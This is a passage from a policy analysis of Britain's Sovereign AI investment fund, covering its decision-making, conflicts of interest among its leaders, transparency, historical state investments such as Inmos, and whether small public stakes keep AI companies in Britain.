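The fund could get quicker evidence from its own deals. Before making an offer, its staff could record how much the company wants to raise and how much private investors have promised in writing. If a company wants £50 million and has promises of £50 million, the fund is replacing private money unless the round grows. If promises have stayed at £30 million for two months, the fund is probably adding something. After deciding, the fund could also record whether more investors joined and what reasons they gave.

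These records could understate private interest, because a founder who wanted the state as a shareholder might play down other offers, and private investors might hold back if they expected public money. But they would be made at the time of the deal, before anyone knew how the company would turn out, and staff already collect much of this information during due diligence. The National Audit Office could examine them in confidence and publish only the totals, to protect the companies' commercial secrets. The fund would have to start keeping them before its next investments, because founders and investors asked several years later will tend to remember the state as more important if the company did well.

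## Whether officials can choose companies well and answer for the choice

Like any venture investor, the fund has to decide quickly, keep its negotiations private and accept that many of its companies will fail. Because it spends public money, it also has to give reasons, keep records and answer questions from people who may hear only about the failures.

### Deciding in three days

At the launch, the unit's chair, James Wise, answered critics who expected it to be slow by describing a recent case. According to Tech.eu, he said that after a company mentioned it was raising money, the unit met the founders on a Monday, did due diligence on Tuesday and made a decision on Wednesday.

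In one day, staff can check who owns a company's shares and call a few people who know the founders, but they can't properly test whether a new kind of chip works. When the fund joins a funding round that an experienced private firm has priced and investigated, it can rely partly on that firm's work, but the result is then weaker evidence of whether officials can choose well. Officials' judgement matters most in small early rounds with few other investors, where public money is also most likely to make a difference.

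Wise's account also leaves some doubt about who made the decisions. He said "we" throughout, which may simply have meant the unit. The unit had not yet appointed the managing partner who now chairs the Investment Committee, and it is unclear who chaired it for the first purchases.

A government spokesperson acknowledged in EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* that the fund couldn't guarantee success for every business, but said it could be confident overall because the AI sector had grown 23 times faster than the economy in the previous year. This is a weak reason for confidence. Share prices already reflect the growth that investors expect, so an industry can grow fast while people who bought its shares lose money. Internet use kept rising after 2000, but many people who bought internet shares that year lost most of what they paid.

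MPs sometimes ask public investors to take more risk. The Treasury Committee concluded that if the National Wealth Fund, a much larger state investor that backs infrastructure and industry, had no failures at all, it would be too cautious. The Stack's *UK wealth fund's approach to risky tech is "unclear" warn MPs* (2025) reported that the committee also warned against too much scrutiny of poor returns. MPs may be less tolerant of failure when a particular company has just collapsed and lost £10 million of public money.

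A company the fund backed in 2026 might not be sold until 2034, and by then the people who chose it may have left. The government has already abolished the post of technology secretary, whose holder launched the unit, according to ITPro's July article *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. A private manager who chooses badly has trouble raising the next fund, but a minister or official can move to another job. Good records made at the time therefore matter more for a public fund than for a private one.

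### The appointment of Suzanne Ashman

The unit named Suzanne Ashman as managing partner in May 2026. Sovereign AI (2026) introduced her as a former general partner at the London venture firms LocalGlobe and Latitude, where she had spent a decade backing British companies, including Tessian (email security) and Open Cosmos (satellites). She therefore had the investing experience that critics say officials lack. Travers Smith thought that the fund's results would depend heavily on its investment team's judgement and that the government had chosen well.

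She is also the daughter-in-law of the former prime minister Tony Blair. An MP asked how the department had assessed both her personal connections and her venture career. Narayan replied that she had been the strongest of more than 60 candidates in a three-month, five-stage competition. Ministers took no part in it and had no authority over the outcome.

Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) adds that members of the unit's own team, other civil servants and outside industry experts interviewed the candidates. The panel also called former colleagues for references. This process is reasonable for a senior job and more open than many venture capital appointments. Outsiders can't rule out that connections influenced the choice, because they can't see the scores or the other candidates, but there is no public evidence of such influence.

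Conflicts of interest are the harder problem, because a good candidate for this job will almost always have them. The unit advertised for someone with a proven record in deeptech investment and a strong network. Such a person has probably invested in the promising British startups that the fund is most likely to want to back, knows their founders, and still has a financial interest in some of them.

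### Her interests in companies the fund has backed

The official declaration says that Ashman must step aside from decisions that might involve a real or perceived conflict of interest, and that she and the department's top official agreed the arrangements in detail. Despite its title, it doesn't list any of her interests.

Some of the interests became public on 4 December 2026, after the business department, DBIST, released them by mistake. The news site The Nerve had asked in October, under the Freedom of Information Act, whether Ashman had investments in AI companies. DBIST replied that answering would cost too much, but attached her private disclosure to the email. It later asked the site to delete the documents.

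Williamson reports that the disclosure includes a conflict-of-interest statement dated 10 November, in which Ashman declares carried interest, a manager's share of profits, in 17 investment vehicles set up by LocalGlobe and Latitude. Company filings connect three of the 17 to CuspAI and OLIX, in which the fund has bought shares. She also personally invested in a third company that the fund has backed. She therefore stands to gain from three of the fund's nine known investments.

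LocalGlobe and Latitude belong to the investment group Phoenix Court, which first invested in CuspAI and OLIX in 2024. It invested in both again in 2026, in CuspAI's July round and in an OLIX round that Williamson dates to August. The state also joined the CuspAI round and announced its OLIX investment on 30 July, so it probably invested alongside her former firm in both cases.

An invented example shows how this could benefit a former partner. Suppose an investment vehicle owns 4% of a company whose value rises by £250 million after the state invests. The vehicle gains £10 million on paper. If its managers receive 20% of the profit and the former partner is entitled to a tenth of their share, the former partner's entitlement grows by £200,000. The conflict exists even if the state's investment caused none of the rise, because the former partner still had a reason to want the state to invest.

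It isn't wrong for Ashman to hold these interests, which she earned in her previous job and declared to her employer. She is also subject to a rule that should have kept her out of the decisions on CuspAI and OLIX. But the government doesn't seem to have published a record of which decisions she stepped aside from, so outsiders can't check that the rule worked. A smaller concern is that the statement is dated about six months after her appointment and three or more months after those two investments. It may update an earlier version, since the official account says the two sides had already settled the arrangements by May.

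### How far stepping aside solves the problem

Recusal, or stepping aside, works best for a single, self-contained decision, such as whether to buy shares in OLIX. It is more awkward for the many later decisions that affect the same company, such as whether to offer it supercomputer time, introduce it to a government customer or buy more shares. The unit also decides how much of its money to direct to AI chips overall, which affects every chip company in Britain.

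Conflicts of interest are easiest to overlook when a decision concerns a competitor. OLIX and Fractile, for example, both design AI chips. Someone with an interest in OLIX could gain if the fund turned Fractile down, or lose if it made Fractile stronger. The rule on "real or perceived" conflicts is broad enough to cover this, but it is unclear whether officials apply it that way.

Recusal also excludes the most experienced person from the decision. LocalGlobe and Latitude have backed many AI companies. If a third of the fund's future investments also overlap with Ashman's interests, she will miss a third of its most important decisions. Her colleagues will make those decisions, and some of them presumably report to her as managing partner. A junior investor might hesitate to criticise a company that the boss once backed, even if she never mentions it.

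Sending every such case to the board of BTI, the company that owns the fund's shares, would reduce this problem. The board doesn't work for the managing partner and can already decide exceptional cases. This would delay some rounds by a few days.

The government could also limit what an official gains. Ashman can't easily sell her carried interest, because it depends on the future sale of companies she doesn't control. But she could agree to give up any value that the part tied to the fund's companies gains after the day the state invested. DSIT has used a similar idea before, in an appointment where its top official could decide whether the appointee kept any gain made on selling shares during the term.

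Tougher terms would put off some good candidates. Incentives are a related problem. If Ashman's government pay includes no share of profits, she could earn more from the success of companies she chose for her old firm than from those she chooses for the state.

MPs have raised the same issue about ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, whose chair, Matt Clifford, took a senior job at Anthropic while keeping his public role. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked in a letter to Narayan whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The question also matters for the fund. Ashman's position seems manageable because she has left her old firm and has interests in a limited number of companies. It would be much harder to defend if she were still choosing investments for that firm.

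### The chair, who still works for a venture firm

Wise, by contrast, is still a partner at Balderton. On his profile there, he describes the government role as supporting "strategy for critical infrastructure for AI", according to TechRound's *UK Government Launch Sovereign AI Unit*.

Ministers appointed Wise directly, whereas they had no part in choosing Ashman. A written answer by the minister Ian Murray (2025, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*) lists Wise as "Sovereign AI Champion" for ten days a year. That is enough time to guide strategy and attract founders, but not to supervise individual deals closely. The answer gives his term as 21 November 2025 to 21 November 2026, and it is unclear whether ministers have renewed it.

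His business interests are partly public because venture investors like to advertise their successes. A speaker biography from London Tech Week lists companies he works with at Balderton, including the business AI company Writer, the energy company Tibber and the drone maker Quantum Systems. Sifted's *James Wise on why the Sovereign AI Unit criticism is wrong* adds the AI company Prior Labs, which the German software firm SAP bought. These selected examples are not a full declaration of his interests and don't show what he personally owns.

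For Wise, access to information is probably a greater risk than voting. A chair may learn which startups are raising money, what terms they would accept and what officials think of their technology. Balderton competes with other firms to invest in such companies. Even if Wise is scrupulous, founders might worry about telling the unit something that a Balderton partner could hear. Balderton isn't among the main investors named in the fund's first nine rounds, so there is no obvious overlap so far.

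The government has dealt with a similar case more openly. Ian Hogarth, a partner at the venture firm Plural, chaired what was then the AI Safety Institute, and the department published his arrangements. He agreed to make no personal gain from his shares in the AI company Stability AI, to stay out of government purchasing decisions in which he had an interest, and not to pass on confidential information. At Plural, he also stepped aside from decisions about AI companies within the institute's remit. This last condition matters most for Wise because it restricts what someone does at the private firm as well as in government.

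DSIT (2024) requires its appointees to declare private interests, including those of close family, that conflict, or might appear to conflict, with their public duties. In June 2026, the index page for these declarations still listed its last update as October 2024, a year before Wise's appointment. Officials may have separately updated the registers it links to, so it is unclear whether a declaration by Wise is public.

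### What the public can find out

The government publishes a good deal about how the fund is supposed to work, but much less about what it has done.

| Information | Is it public? |
|---|---|
| Names of the companies | Yes |
| Size of the whole funding round | For six of the nine companies |
| How much the fund invested and what percentage it owns | No, though company filings should eventually show this |
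| Who approves investments | In outline, but not the committee's spending limit |
| Why the committee chose each company | Only in general terms, in press releases |
| How the unit appointed its managing partner | Yes |
| The managing partner's financial interests | Only through the leak |
| The chair's financial interests | Partly, through biographies |
| Target for returns and accepted level of loss | No |

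The government says it withholds the amounts because they are commercially sensitive. This argument has some merit. If other founders knew that the fund had paid £8 million for a small stake in one company, they could use the figure in their own negotiations. A company may also not want its rivals to know how much of its money came from the state, and a small public investment could look like a lack of confidence in the company.

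The argument weakens once a funding round has closed. The British Business Bank published how much it invested in Ineffable Intelligence, without obvious harm to the bank or the company. The fund could do the same, or publish each amount a year after the purchase.

It could also publish yearly totals without identifying individual deals. Boardwave compares the taxpayer to a limited partner, an outside investor in a private fund. Limited partners normally get regular reports on what the fund has spent, how it values each company and how much cash it has paid back, so the taxpayer is poorly informed by comparison.

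People can request the missing information under the Freedom of Information Act. A public body can refuse if disclosure would damage someone's commercial interests, but it must weigh that damage against the public interest, and the requester can complain to an independent regulator. A department can also refuse any request that would cost it more than £600, which the rules treat as 24 hours of work. DBIST refused the request about Ashman on cost grounds. The request may have been broad enough to justify this, but the department evidently had a document that answered much of it.

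The government had a similar problem earlier with Clifford, who also advised the prime minister on AI. Democracy for Sale reported in *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* that it understood DSIT had withheld details of his firm's investments as commercially sensitive. It later got the full list through a freedom of information request, and the list showed interests in almost 500 technology companies. In both cases the interests became public later, and did more damage, than if the department had published them at the start.

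Each time the fund invests, a reasonable minimum would be to name anyone who stepped aside from the decision and the type of interest they had. The OLIX press release, for example, could have included one sentence saying that the managing partner had a profit share in an existing investor and took no part in the decision. Publishing every small holding of every official would be excessive.

### The National Enterprise Board and Inmos

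People who doubt that officials can choose companies often point to the 1970s. Harold Wilson's Labour government created the National Enterprise Board in 1975 to buy shares in British industry, with a limit that could rise to £1 billion.

Most of its money went into rescues. The largest by far was British Leyland, a carmaker that received more than £2 billion from successive governments over about a decade. In 1988 the government sold what remained, by then called the Rover Group, for £150 million. The financial return was terrible, but ministers were trying to save hundreds of thousands of jobs, and nobody expected the growth that a venture fund looks for. The rescue is therefore weak evidence of how officials would choose AI startups.

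The chipmaker Inmos is a much closer comparison. The board set it up in 1978 with two American engineers and the British computer designer Iann Barron. Inmos made memory chips and later the transputer, a processor designed so that many could work on one problem together. This was an early version of the approach AI computing now depends on.

The state put about £65 million into Inmos shares and guaranteed some of the company's loans. In 1984 Margaret Thatcher's government sold the state's 76% to the electronics group Thorn EMI for £95 million, a gain of about £30 million. But prices in general had risen by roughly three-quarters since 1978, so in real terms the state did little more than get its money back. It was also lucky to sell when it did, because the market for memory chips collapsed the following year and Inmos needed much more money. Thorn EMI sold Inmos to a French-Italian company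 in 1989.

Inmos has fairly been called both a success and a failure. Its technology was ahead of its time and the taxpayer made a nominal profit, but the company never became a lasting commercial success. The deal carried far more risk than the Sovereign AI Fund takes with one company. The £65 million would be around £300 million in today's money, more than half the unit's original budget. The state was also the majority owner, and no private venture firm helped set the price.

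The board's investment in Celltech looks more like the fund's usual deal. In 1980 the board provided 44% of the £12 million that started this biotechnology company, and private investors supplied the rest. Officials had picked a good company, which became one of Britain's leading biotechnology firms. But the state sold its shares long before the Belgian company UCB bought Celltech for about £1.5 billion in 2004, so it missed most of the benefit.

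### The Future Fund and the British Business Bank

During the pandemic, the government invested in startups on a much larger scale through the Future Fund, which lent £1.14 billion to 1,190 companies in 2020 and early 2021. The loans ranged from £125,000 to £5 million, and private investors had to at least match them. The loans normally turned into shares at a discount when the company next raised money.

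The government became a shareholder in some odd companies this way, including Bolton Wanderers football club and a firm that organises sex parties. It also backed Vaccitech, whose founders helped invent the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine and which later listed on the American stock market. By 2024 well over a hundred of the companies had become insolvent. The final result will depend on a few of the survivors.

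Any company that met the Future Fund's published conditions and had matching private money could get a standard loan, so civil servants didn't choose which companies to back. Some of the best startups probably stayed away because they could raise money on better terms elsewhere. The scheme is often used as evidence that civil servants pick badly, but it is better evidence of what happens when the state invests without choosing.

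The British Business Bank, by contrast, invests carefully but mostly leaves the choice of companies to private managers. Its arm for growing companies, British Patient Capital, started in 2018 with £2.5 billion to invest over ten years. The bank reported a profit of several hundred million pounds for 2021–22, when technology valuations were high, and a loss the following year, after they had fallen. Most of the change was in the estimated value of companies the bank still owned, and did not reflect worse choices by its managers.

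Private management doesn't guarantee good returns either. In 2009 the National Audit Office examined publicly backed venture funds run by private managers and found that the early funds were performing poorly. It also criticised the responsible department for not setting clear targets to judge them against.

| Investment | Public money | Financial result | How closely it resembles the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
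| British Leyland | More than £2 billion | Very large loss | Hardly at all. It was a rescue of an old company |
| Inmos | About £65 million in shares | Sold for £95 million, close to break-even after inflation | A new chip company, but with majority state ownership |
| Celltech | About £5 million | Company later worth £1.5 billion, after the state had sold | Closely. The state had a minority stake beside private investors |
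| Future Fund | £1.14 billion | Not yet known | Similar companies, but officials didn't choose them |
| British Patient Capital | £2.5 billion over ten years | Varies a lot with valuations | Similar companies, but private managers chose most of them |

These cases don't show that officials generally choose badly, but they give little reason for confidence either, since the two closest comparisons are single companies from more than forty years ago. The state's worst losses came when it was trying to save jobs, so the main warning for the fund is that ministers may want to rescue a well-known company in its portfolio that runs out of money. The £10 million limit gives the fund a good reason to refuse.

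### Why one failure or success says little

Suppose one investment team is twice as good as another at the most important part of the job, picking great successes that can pay for all the failures. Each company the stronger team picks has a 1 in 15 chance of becoming such a success, compared with 1 in 30 for the weaker team. These odds are invented but plausible for early-stage investing.

| | Stronger team | Weaker team |
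|---|---|---|
| Great successes expected from 45 companies | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chance of none among the first nine | 54% | 74% |
| Chance of one or none among all 45 | 19% | 55% |
| Chance of three or more among all 45 | 58% | 19% |

The fund has made nine investments, and after that many even the stronger team would probably have no great success. After 45, it would still have about a 1 in 5 chance of doing no better than the weaker team usually does, and the weaker team would have the same chance of looking excellent. One company's collapse is not evidence of bad judgement, because either team would back dozens of companies that fail or disappoint.

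The table also assumes that each company succeeds or fails independently, which is too generous for a fund that buys only AI companies. If investors lose interest in AI, nearly all of its companies will fall in value together, while a continued boom could lift even a badly chosen portfolio. Evaluators should therefore compare the fund's return with those of private funds that bought similar companies in the same years, as well as with the government's cost of borrowing.

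Early profits on paper call for the same caution. Suppose that after five years the fund has spent £200 million, received £20 million from sales and owns shares with an estimated value of £280 million. The sales and shares together are worth 1.5 times what the fund spent, but it has received only a tenth of its spending back in cash. Investors report both figures because the estimated value of the shares can turn out to be badly wrong.

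The fund's aims beyond financial return make its investments harder to judge. A company might lose the state's money but train two hundred engineers who go on to start better companies, or keep a chip design available to the armed forces. These are real benefits, but they also let officials excuse a bad investment as strategic, or a failed strategy by pointing to the return. To prevent this, the committee should write down what it expects from each company before it invests, including what would count as failure.

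### What auditors and MPs could check now

The National Audit Office could assess officials' investment decisions before the companies are sold. It has legal powers to see the documents of the departments it audits, so it could examine whether decisions were sensible given what officials knew at the time. Returns alone are an unreliable test of judgement because a sensible investment can lose money and a careless one can succeed by luck.

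For a sample of purchases and rejections, auditors could check:

- whether the committee recorded its reasons before it invested, including the main arguments against
- whether the fund paid the same price as private investors in the round, for the same kind of shares
- whether anyone with an interest in the company, or in a competitor, attended the meeting or saw the papers
- how the companies that the committee rejected have done since
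- whether staff lower the estimated value of struggling companies promptly.

The list of rejected companies could be particularly useful for judging how well officials choose, though nobody outside the fund hears about these companies. If they regularly do better than the companies the fund chose, the selection is poor even if the portfolio makes money. The comparison would start to give results within two or three years, once both groups have tried to raise more money.

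By law, the National Audit Office can't question the merits of the government's policy. It could report that the fund chooses carelessly or that its records are poor, but whether the state should be choosing AI companies at all is a matter for Parliament.

MPs have mostly used written questions so far, and ministers have answered several of them with nearly identical paragraphs. A committee could learn more by questioning Ashman and Wise in person, partly in private if necessary. It could ask who chairs the Investment Committee when Ashman steps aside, how often that has happened, and whether Wise sees information about companies that Balderton might want to invest in. The unit could answer all three questions without revealing share prices.

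## Whether a small public stake keeps a company in Britain

Ministers have said they will judge the fund partly on whether it keeps AI companies in Britain, but the fund doesn't require those companies to stay. A company can also leave only in part. It might keep a London headquarters after an American firm buys it, or keep its British owners but hire most of its engineers in California.

### What "sovereign" can mean

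People use the word for at least four different facts about a company:

- where it is registered, which decides the company law it comes under and affects its tax
- who owns it, which decides who gets the profits and who can sell it
- where its staff and computers are, which decides who gets the jobs and the know-how
- whether the state can rely on its products in a crisis, including one in which a foreign government wants to cut Britain off.

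A chip startup in Bristol could have British registration, owners and staff and still be unreliable in a crisis, because it would probably need American design software and a Taiwanese factory. In a March 2026 debate recorded by Westminster Brief, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, said American export rules could restrict access to advanced chips and could immediately cut a British company off from cloud services and AI tools. Another member of her committee suggested defining sovereign technology as technology a foreign power could not switch off.

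The government had no agreed definition at the time. Onwurah told the debate that the digital minister, Ian Murray, had promised her committee one, but that the committee had heard nothing since. Onwurah (2026) then asked Narayan in a letter what "minimum capability" Britain needed in AI. Narayan (2026) replied on 15 April with a list of programmes, including the fund, but did not name a minimum.

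Ministers came closer to defining sovereignty in June, when Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that it meant Britain having the "capability, access and influence" to make sure that important technologies serve its interests, according to Parallel Parliament. A week later Narayan wrote that the fund "does not seek total self-sufficiency" and aims to increase Britain's resilience, choice and influence. Sovereign AI calls this building a "sovereign edge" instead of a "sovereign wall".

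The aim in these statements is closer to bargaining power, since other countries will hesitate to cut Britain off if they need something it makes. None of the statements requires British ownership. The US International Trade Administration tells American exporters that Britain sees sovereign AI as "about leverage, not control". Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) also recommends leverage, built on alliances as well as national strengths. The Tony Blair Institute's *AI isolationism would be a mistake* argues that no country can be fully sovereign in AI, and that a country could weaken itself by trying to control all the infrastructure AI depends on.

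*Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, defines AI sovereignty more strictly than ministers do, as a nation's capacity to "develop, control, and govern" the technology according to its own priorities. A foreign-owned company could easily meet the ministers' definition without meeting this one.

The ministers' version is more realistic for a country of Britain's size, but it is so loose that the fund could hardly fail to meet it, because almost any good AI company in London gives Britain a little more capability or influence.

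### What a small shareholder can block

Shareholders in a British company make most of their decisions by voting, normally with one vote per share. The table shows what one shareholder can do alone in a private company under the Companies Act 2006.

| Share of the votes | What the holder can do |
|---|---|
| 5% | Make the directors call a shareholders' meeting, or put a written proposal to the other shareholders |
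| More than 10% | Usually stop a buyer from using the Act to force out the last shareholders after a takeover offer |
| More than 25% | Block changes to the company's constitution and other decisions that need a 75% majority |
| More than 50% | Appoint and remove directors |

The fund's stakes are probably near the bottom of this table or below it. At the published valuations, its £10 million maximum would have bought about 3% of Agon, 0.5% of CuspAI and 0.2% of Fractile. To get more than 25% for £10 million, the fund would have to invest in a company worth less than £40 million after the round.

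Venture investors also get rights by contract, but these often help the majority more than a small holder. A sale of the company usually needs the approval of a proportion of investors set in the contract. Most contracts also include a drag-along clause, which requires everyone else to sell on the same terms if the agreed majority accepts an offer. A fund with 3% and ordinary venture terms would therefore have to sell its shares to a foreign buyer that the other shareholders had accepted, even if ministers opposed the deal.

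Shareholders have even less say over where a company works. The directors can usually open an office in San Francisco, hire there and move the chief executive without a shareholder vote. Moving the registration is harder because it usually takes a "flip", in which shareholders swap their shares for shares in a new foreign parent company. A small shareholder might refuse, but many venture contracts have a clause that can require it to swap.

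The fund may still have some influence, though this does not amount to a veto. It can ask questions, warn ministers early that a sale is coming, and remind the founders how the government has helped them.

### How a golden share differs

A golden share is a share, often with a face value of £1, that carries a veto over certain decisions. The company's constitution grants the veto regardless of how much of the company the holder owns. British governments kept golden shares in several companies they privatised in the 1980s. Those in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems still protect rules that stop any one foreign shareholder from owning more than 15%.

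A more recent example is the satellite company OneWeb, which the government helped rescue from bankruptcy in 2020. When OneWeb merged with the French company Eutelsat in 2023, the government became a minority shareholder in the combined group but kept a special share in OneWeb, with rights over matters such as national security.

A golden share works only if ministers want to use it. The government had one in the carmaker Jaguar that would have prevented a takeover until the end of 1990. In 1989 ministers gave it up, and Ford bought the company.

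The fund advertises ordinary market terms, and there is no sign that it has golden shares, which would give it a veto over certain company decisions. Outsiders can check for golden shares because a company's constitution is public at Companies House and would normally set them out. A private shareholder agreement could contain a similar veto, and the public would not be able to see it.

Subsidy law wouldn't prevent the fund from asking for a veto over foreign buyers, because the law limits terms that are too generous to the company, and a veto makes them less generous. But founders with other offers would refuse. Suppose investors value a company at £100 million, but would value it a tenth lower if the state had a veto. Its shareholders would lose £10 million, the most the fund invests at once. If the fund paid a higher price to make up for that, the extra might count as a subsidy.

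A veto would make more sense for a few companies that the armed forces or other essential services depend on. Agon may become one of these, but a company that designs new materials probably won't.

### What the unit asks of companies

The unit's conditions about Britain apply mostly to the support it gives without buying shares. Free supercomputer time and visa refunds depend on research in Britain, and the research contracts are for UK-registered companies that build AI in the UK. A company that moved its research abroad would lose access to this support, but it could keep the money the fund had paid for shares.

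This gives small companies some reason to stay, but that reason weakens as they grow, because computing worth £2 million matters much less to a company that has just raised £200 million.

The unit also tries to attract companies to Britain by paying the legal fees of overseas startups that restructure as UK companies. These fees can be high, mainly because of tax. Under American rules, a new British parent may still be taxed as an American company if the old shareholders own at least 80% of it and the group does too little of its business in Britain.

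Moving a company's registration to Britain puts it under British law and makes its main shareholders easier to identify, which is useful to a state that wants to own part of it. But the move doesn't change who owns the company or where its engineers work. The company could also move its registration back later if an American investor insisted, and no public document shows that it would have to repay the legal fees.

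Israel sets a firmer condition on its research grants. Companies that take them from its innovation agency need permission to transfer the resulting technology abroad, and normally have to pay to do so. The payment can reach six times the grant plus interest, or about half that if most of the research jobs stay in Israel for several years.

If Britain applied the higher limit to £2 million of free computing, a company that sold its technology to a foreign buyer would owe up to £12 million. That wouldn't stop a £1 billion sale, but it would pay for the same amount of computing for six more companies. It might stop a £20 million sale, which could hurt a struggling company that needed a buyer. The lower charge for keeping jobs in the country is probably the best part to copy, because it rewards the company for doing what Britain wants and leaves the owners free to sell.

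### The power to block a takeover

The government can block some takeovers without owning any shares. The National Security and Investment Act 2021, which came into force in January 2022, lets ministers examine a purchase that might threaten national security. They can then approve it, attach conditions, block it or order the buyer to undo it.

A buyer must notify the government before its holding passes 25%, 50% or 75% of a company in certain sensitive fields. If it completes the purchase without approval, the deal has no legal effect. Officials have 30 working days for an initial review, and can take at least another 30 if they have concerns. Ministers can also call in deals for review that didn't require notification, including purchases of smaller stakes that bring real influence and purchases of patents or code. They can do this for up to five years after a deal.

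AI is one of the sensitive fields, but the original rules on compulsory notification covered only AI used to identify or track people, objects or events, AI in advanced robotics, and AI for cyber security. Augur, whose software monitors public places for unusual behaviour, would clearly be covered. A company that uses AI to design medicines might not be, although ministers could still call in its sale.

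In July 2022, ministers used the Act to block a deal for the first time, stopping the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Later that year they ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86% of a semiconductor factory in Newport. The eventual buyer, Vishay, was American. Ministers can therefore use the Act to block a particular buyer, but not to provide a British one.

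Such orders are rare. The government received just over 900 notifications in the year to March 2024 and made final orders in five cases. The Act also covers only national security, so ministers can't use it just because a sale would cost jobs or send profits abroad. They would probably struggle to argue that an ordinary American technology company threatened Britain's security, because the government already buys so much from such companies.

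The fund could make these decisions more awkward. The Cabinet Office took over this screening in 2023 and now also speaks for the unit. Unless the July 2026 reorganisation separated these two roles, its ministers might have to decide whether to block a sale that would earn the fund a large profit.

### Odyssey and the companies with American parents

Odyssey was one of the first six startups to get free supercomputer time. The blog Be Categorical says Odyssey is incorporated in the United States and has its headquarters in Menlo Park, California. Its chief executive also works in California, while its other co-founder, technology chief Jeff Hawke, is in London with some of the senior staff.

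In June 2026, two months after the unit announced the free computing, Odyssey raised $310 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). The investors included Amazon and the investment arms of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, according to *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (The Irish Times, 2026).

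Odyssey could still meet the unit's published criteria for receiving computing time, which require research in Britain but not a British headquarters. Britain gets some research jobs, and engineers in London gain experience training a large model. But Odyssey is a weak example of the "homegrown" company that the word "sovereign" suggests. If the company does well, most of the profit will go to shareholders outside Britain, and the state has not announced that it owns any shares.

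Three weeks after that round, Darling (2026), a campaigner, wrote in *Who owns the future?* that American owners controlled more than a third of the companies the fund had backed. He based this on government replies that his organisation, The New Contract, had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The New Statesman article doesn't name the companies.

By early June the government had announced support for nine companies, buying shares in three and giving six free computing. More than a third of nine means at least four companies. Be Categorical mentions Odyssey and two other supported startups with British operations and American holding companies. The fourth could be Isomorphic Labs, which is partly owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. This list is a guess, but it is consistent with both accounts.

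If the finding is right, it combines two different kinds of company: those with an American holding company, which may be little more than paperwork, and those owned by an American corporation such as Alphabet. Suppose a startup's British founders and staff own 70% of a parent registered in Delaware. Most of the profit would go to people in Britain, and the unit's offer of legal fees could help pay to move the registration there. Moving the registration of a company that Alphabet owns would not change who controls it.

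The finding also combines share purchases with free computing. Sovereign AI's *Frequently asked questions* distinguishes "portfolio companies" from "compute recipients", and only three of the nine were portfolio companies. So the state probably owned part of only one of the four American-owned companies.

Darling adds that the government attached no conditions to the investments, which left the state "helpless" to stop the companies from moving or selling to a technology giant. He is largely right about moving but overstates the case on sales, because ministers could still use the 2021 Act if a sale threatened national security.

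The table compares three supported companies on the four meanings of "sovereign".

| | Isomorphic Labs | Odyssey | Fractile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Britain | United States | Britain |
| Ownership | Alphabet and outside investors | Founders and investors, including Amazon | Founders and investors, many of them American |
| Headquarters and staff | London headquarters | Headquarters in California, some senior staff in London | Bristol and London |
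| Reliability in a crisis | No public agreement with the state | No public agreement with the state | The state has ordered its chips, but probably depends on foreign factories to make them |

In *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company*, the UK Government accurately described Isomorphic as a "London-founded and headquartered company" but left out who owns it. A reader could easily take "British-founded" to mean British-owned.

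American investors also led most of the largest rounds that the fund joined. This doesn't make the companies American straight away. The investors in Fractile's November round, for example, together bought only about a tenth of the company. But if a startup sells 20% of itself in each of four rounds, its original shareholders end up with 41%. Well before then, the new investors will usually have board seats and a say over any sale.

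### What foreign money can do for Britain

Supporters of the fund can reply that companies often need foreign money to grow in Britain. Lloyd told the Lords that the foreign investment already arriving showed how attractive the country was.

If Fractile spends half of the £541 million from its latest round on staff in Britain who cost £150,000 a year each, that half will pay for about 1,800 years of work. The fund's maximum of £10 million would pay for 67 years. If Fractile refused American money to stay British-owned, it would have to be much smaller, unless British pension funds changed how they invest very quickly.

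This argument is weakened by the fact that owners can change their minds. When the Japanese firm SoftBank bought the Cambridge chip designer Arm in 2016, it promised to keep the headquarters there and to double Arm's British staff within five years. Britain's takeover rules made these promises binding. In March 2022, about six months after the promises expired, Arm announced that it would cut up to 15% of its staff, mostly in Britain and the United States. It listed in New York the following year, but its headquarters is still in Cambridge.

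The state owned no shares in Arm when SoftBank bought it, but still got five years of binding commitments because takeover rules let a buyer make them and SoftBank wanted the deal to go through smoothly. Those rules mainly cover companies with publicly traded shares, so a startup's buyer would have to make a separate agreement with the government.

Foreign ownership seems acceptable when the alternative is a company that stays small, but less so when Britain couldn't replace the product in an emergency. In that case the state needs more specific protection than shares or jobs provide, such as a contract that lets it keep running the software if the supplier withdraws. The unit's research contracts, which give the government a right to use the new work, come closer to this than its share purchases do.

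### DeepMind with a 5% public stake

Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Politicians often cite the sale as the kind of loss the fund should prevent. Suppose a fund like this one had owned 5% of DeepMind when Google made its offer.

With a 5% stake in DeepMind, the government could not have stopped the company's sale. It could have called a shareholders' meeting, but it would have lost the vote, and a drag-along clause would have made it sell with everyone else. Merger law wouldn't have helped much either. Ministers could intervene only on a few grounds, and usually only if the company had large British sales or the deal affected a large part of a market, and DeepMind had almost no sales.

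The taxpayer would have received £20 million. That would have been an excellent return if the fund had bought the shares for £1 million a few years earlier, and it could have paid for two more investments of the largest size. But the public would have missed nearly all of DeepMind's later growth, because Google would have owned the shares.

A golden share could have stopped the sale if DeepMind's early investors, several of them foreign, had accepted one and ministers had been willing to use it. DeepMind would then have needed another source of money. It lost about £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019, together nearly twice the unit's original budget, and in 2019 its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. An independent DeepMind might have spent less, or earned more by selling its technology, but it would probably have had to raise most of the money from American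 investors. It could still have ended up largely American-owned, with fewer researchers.

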